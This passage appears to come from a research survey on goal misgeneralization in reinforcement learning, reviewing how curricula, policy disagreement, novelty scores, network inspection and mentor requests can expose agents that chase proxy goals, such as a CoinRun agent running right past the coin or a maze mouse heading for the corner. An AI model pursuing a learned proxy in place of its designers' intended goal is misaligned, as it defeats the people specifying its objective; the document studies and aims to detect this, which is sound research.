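The third row shows the main advantage of disagreement. Neither policy ever reaches the cheese, so every score that needs an occasional success is zero or below, but disagreement still identifies the level. It does so even if the reward on that level is incorrect.

The fourth row is a false alarm, because no policy can get any reward there. Another kind occurs when two routes to the cheese are equally short and the policies take different ones. Comparing where the policies end up instead of their moves would remove this second kind.

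In the last row, both policies have learned the same proxy, so their disagreement is zero however badly they perform. This is likely if the policies, like PAIRED's two agents, differ only in their random starting points. They must therefore be pushed to differ, which works only if the proxy and intended goals lead to different behavior on some of the levels used for this.

Those levels may also have to be common. If all four combinations of animal and background appear equally often in the unlabeled photos, an animal head and a background head agree on half of them, so their answers are independent. But if only 1% of the photos show an animal on the wrong background, the two heads agree 99% of the time. Training would then push the heads away from the pair of rules the designer wants to find. Consistent with this, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023)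 reports that methods of this type were highly sensitive to the mix of unlabeled data, and that adding more heads did not solve the problem.

### Disagreement in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to the game in which agents learn to go right instead of getting the coin. To their knowledge, nobody had used the approach in reinforcement learning before. Their agent first trained with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. From these recordings, the ACE algorithm produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

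A "prudent" agent pursued the average of both hypotheses. For a second agent, a person picked the correct hypothesis after looking at one image of success under each, and the agent then trained on it for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

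A single answer from a person therefore made a clear difference, and the chosen agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers did not report how often an agent trained on the true reward in such levels would succeed, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses came from a wrong goal. ACE is also proprietary, so it is difficult for others to check how it produced the hypotheses.

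All 50 exploration levels came from a generator that placed the coin randomly. If only 1% of levels had a displaced coin, a random set of 50 would contain no such levels about 60% of the time, and in those cases ACE would have had no levels that could distinguish the hypotheses.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another way to get varied behavior, which is to train one policy to cover several possible rewards. In a simple test, the policy chose good actions for every reward, in proportion to that reward's weight. Ordinary training with little randomness settled on actions that suited the most heavily weighted rewards. A policy trained to cover several rewards could supply the variety that a disagreement score needs, but someone has to list those rewards, which requires guesses about the goal.

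### Levels that give the agent new experiences

Even if every policy has learned the same proxy, a distinguishing level may still lead to situations that the agent has never been in. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a level score, CENIE, on this kind of novelty. It keeps a record of the agent's recent experience as pairs of a situation s and an action a, and fits a probability distribution p to them. The score for a new level is

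novelty = −(1/T) Σ log p(s_t, a_t),

averaged over the T steps of the agent's attempt. It is high when the attempt consists of pairs that were rare in recent training. The curriculum then chooses a level with probability

α × (probability from its novelty rank) + (1 − α) × (probability from its regret rank),

where α sets the weight of novelty.

A mouse that always runs to the corner could get a high novelty score in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. On ordinary levels, the episode ends when it reaches the corner, so it has never waited there. Suppose familiar pairs contribute 2 to the sum and unfamiliar ones 10. If the mouse runs for 20 familiar steps and then waits for 108 unfamiliar ones, the score is (20 × 2 + 108 × 10) / 128 = 8.75, compared with 2 on an ordinary level. Under the regret estimates that gave this maze a score of zero, it would have dropped out of the buffer, but novelty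 scoring could keep it there long enough for the mouse to reach the cheese by chance.

However, a maze with an unusual pattern of walls could score 10 even if the mouse solves it perfectly. We learn nothing about goals from most of the novel levels, but novelty can still be a useful filter. If 0.5% of levels are distinguishing and all of them are among the most novel 5%, then 10% of those novel levels are distinguishing. That is well above the 1.25% that was enough in the earlier example to rule out a mouse that always runs to the corner.

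This calculation is optimistic for two reasons. First, CENIE uses only what the agent experiences, so if the mouse sees just the squares around it, cheese off its route adds nothing to the score. Second, waiting in an empty corner becomes familiar once the mouse has trained on a few such mazes, so the score falls even if the mouse still never looks for the cheese.

CENIE did well in capability tests. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, adding it to PLR raised the success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%. In the two-legged walking task, PLR agents covered 55% of the mapped range of situations and actions with CENIE and 43% without it. Neither result shows how CENIE would affect proxy-goal pursuit. In two of the three benchmarks, walking and car racing, the goal is the same in every level.

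Teoh and colleagues also describe an older novelty score that comes closer to comparing goals. Enhanced POET, a method that trains many agents at once, ranks the agents by their return on each level and treats a level as novel if it produces an unusual ranking. If one agent sought the cheese and the rest sought the corner, the cheese-seeker would rank first on a level that distinguishes the two goals, while ordinary levels would not separate the agents. The method needs a lot of compute because it runs every agent on every level, and like PAIRED, it is weak when all the agents share a proxy goal.

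### Levels that are hard to predict

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a different signal to the regret estimate. They train a second network to predict what the agent will observe after each action, and compute

estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error.

Regret depends partly on what would happen after the best action. An agent can misjudge that outcome because its value estimates are wrong or because it doesn't know how the environment works. Positive value loss reflects only the errors in value estimates.

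On a distinguishing level where the mouse never succeeds, positive value loss is zero, so any score has to come from the prediction error. But walls and movement work the same way wherever the cheese is, so if the mouse has a limited view, the prediction may be wrong only when the corner comes into sight without cheese. Suppose the error is 1 at that step and 0.01 at the other 127. The average error is then about 0.018, compared with 0.01 on an ordinary level. The ordinary level in the earlier table also had a positive value loss of 0.2, so α would have to be above roughly 26 for the distinguishing level to rank higher.

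TRACED also prioritizes levels that help the agent on other levels. It measures this "co-learnability" by how much the estimated regret on the replayed levels falls after training on a given level. When the agent pursues a proxy goal, this measure can have the wrong sign. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, if training on one distinguishing maze raises the mouse's success rate on another from 0 to 0.1, the positive value loss on the second maze rises from 0 to 0.02. This would lower the first maze's co-learnability even though training on it helped.

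TRACED works well for building capable agents. After the same number of updates, its agents solved 22% more test mazes on average than ACCEL's, and training took only 6% longer. Cho and colleagues did not test it on agents with a wrong goal.

### What a network can reveal on ordinary levels

When the cheese is in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse can behave identically, but their networks may still differ. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) trained several policies to imitate the same expert and used a formal checking program to select those that behaved exactly alike. Some of these policies relied on different parts of the input, and groups of them could be more robust than single policies when the environment changed. Policies that behave identically can therefore differ in ways that matter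 later, though this result doesn't show that they had different goals.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 region in the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

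The researchers first looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path. A few test mazes with the cheese nearby could therefore have made this mouse look safe.

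About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. To check what these channels did, they replaced the values with ones from a different maze. The mouse's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze.

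So this mouse often ignored the cheese even though its network represented where the cheese was. That suggests a test for ordinary levels: a designer could leave the real cheese in the corner, edit the network so that it represents the cheese as being elsewhere, and see whether the mouse still runs to the corner. The designer would need to know what the true goal refers to, but wouldn't need to guess the proxy.

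A mouse that ignores the edit may still be seeking the cheese rather than the corner. Mini and colleagues found that moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. They identified the channels by looking through them, which would be hard to repeat at every stage of training.

The decision-tree policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* was much easier to read. It solved its one training level consistently, but the tree showed that it had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. A policy retrained with the goal and the lava in random places solved the varied levels. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), presents the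 same case.

The training environment contained no level that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended goal, so no level score could solve the problem. Inspecting the policy was still enough to show that the level generator had to change.

The method works only when the tree itself is the policy. Researchers can also train an ordinary network and fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave differently, so a designer who reads it could draw the wrong conclusion about the network. On one of the grid tasks with lava, networks earned an average reward of 0.76, while small trees fitted to a network earned 0.46.

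### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that can recognize an unfamiliar situation could ask someone what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the far right and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with displaced coins. At each step, a rule determined whether to replace the agent's move with the expert's.

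Under five of the rules, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next move. Two others used an anomaly detector trained on ordinary levels, one applied to the game image and the other to the network's internal representation of it.

All seven rules for when to ask for help did better than no help. But asking at random moments worked significantly better than the five rules based on uncertainty, and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The agent that asked based on uncertainty rarely did so when it reached the coin, and usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

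The researchers also trained two rules directly on levels with displaced coins to find out how well a rule could do. The rule that used the game image triggered a request for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin.

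The maze network did represent the cheese, and the difference in training may explain why. The cheese moved around within a small region, so tracking it helped the mouse find the reward. The coin was always next to the wall, so the agent could reach it without tracking it. If a designer searches a network for the object that defines the true goal and finds no trace of it, that is a warning sign, and the search requires only ordinary levels.

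Asking for help too late matters less in a curriculum than in real use, because the program scores a level after the attempt is over. If an agent becomes uncertain only at the empty wall, its uncertainty still marks the level as unusual, with no need for a lucky success. Cho and colleagues note that earlier research had already tried scoring levels by a policy's uncertainty about its moves, though for building capability. Trinh and colleagues did not use this uncertainty to choose training levels, and a difficult jump could make an agent as uncertain as a missing coin would.

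*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed up with a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments. The agent had to decide when to hand control to the expert and when to take it back, without having practised with the expert. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

Theory suggests why the coin is a hard case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. An agent that follows advice from situation s′ in situation s loses at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant. A displaced coin changes only a few pixels, so the distance is small, but the right move may be completely different. If the distance is 0.05 and following the old advice loses the full reward of 1, L has to be at least 20. With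 L that large, the agent would have to treat even tiny changes as unfamiliar and ask about most of them.

### Who decides which behavior is right

In each of these studies, the information about the right behavior came from outside the signal. Lee and colleagues used labels, Armstrong and colleagues asked a person to choose between two images, and Trinh and colleagues used an expert trained on the true reward. The decision-tree study compared the tree with the task description.

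Some such source is necessary, because training on ordinary levels alone can produce an agent with either goal, as in the lemma from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Selecting levels for disagreement or novelty can add one where the two goals lead to different behavior, but the agent's goal will change only if something on that level favors the right goal. A correct reward can do this if the agent sometimes earns it. A mouse that never reaches the cheese may also need a demonstration or a reason to explore.

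The table shows which of these signals have guided a curriculum and which ones researchers have tried on agents with a wrong goal.

| Signal | Used to choose training levels? | Tried on agents with a wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between policies | Only in a related form, as unusual rankings in Enhanced POET | Yes, in CoinRun |
| Novelty of experience | Yes | Yes, but only as anomaly detectors that decided when to ask for help |
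| Prediction error | Yes | No |
| Cheese-tracking channels | No | Yes, in a maze |
| Readable decision trees | No | Yes, in one grid world |
| Uncertainty about moves | Yes | Yes, but only to decide when to ask for help |

None of these studies tested whether choosing levels by such a signal corrects a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how curricula that maximize diversity affect goal misgeneralization. They thought such curricula might help to the extent that they increase training on distinguishing levels.

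Until someone runs that test, a designer could use these signals to choose which levels a person should check. If one in ten of the most novel levels is distinguishing, a person who watches the agent on 29 of those levels has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one distinguishing level. The person would still have to recognize that a mouse sitting in an empty corner is pursuing the wrong goal rather than lost.
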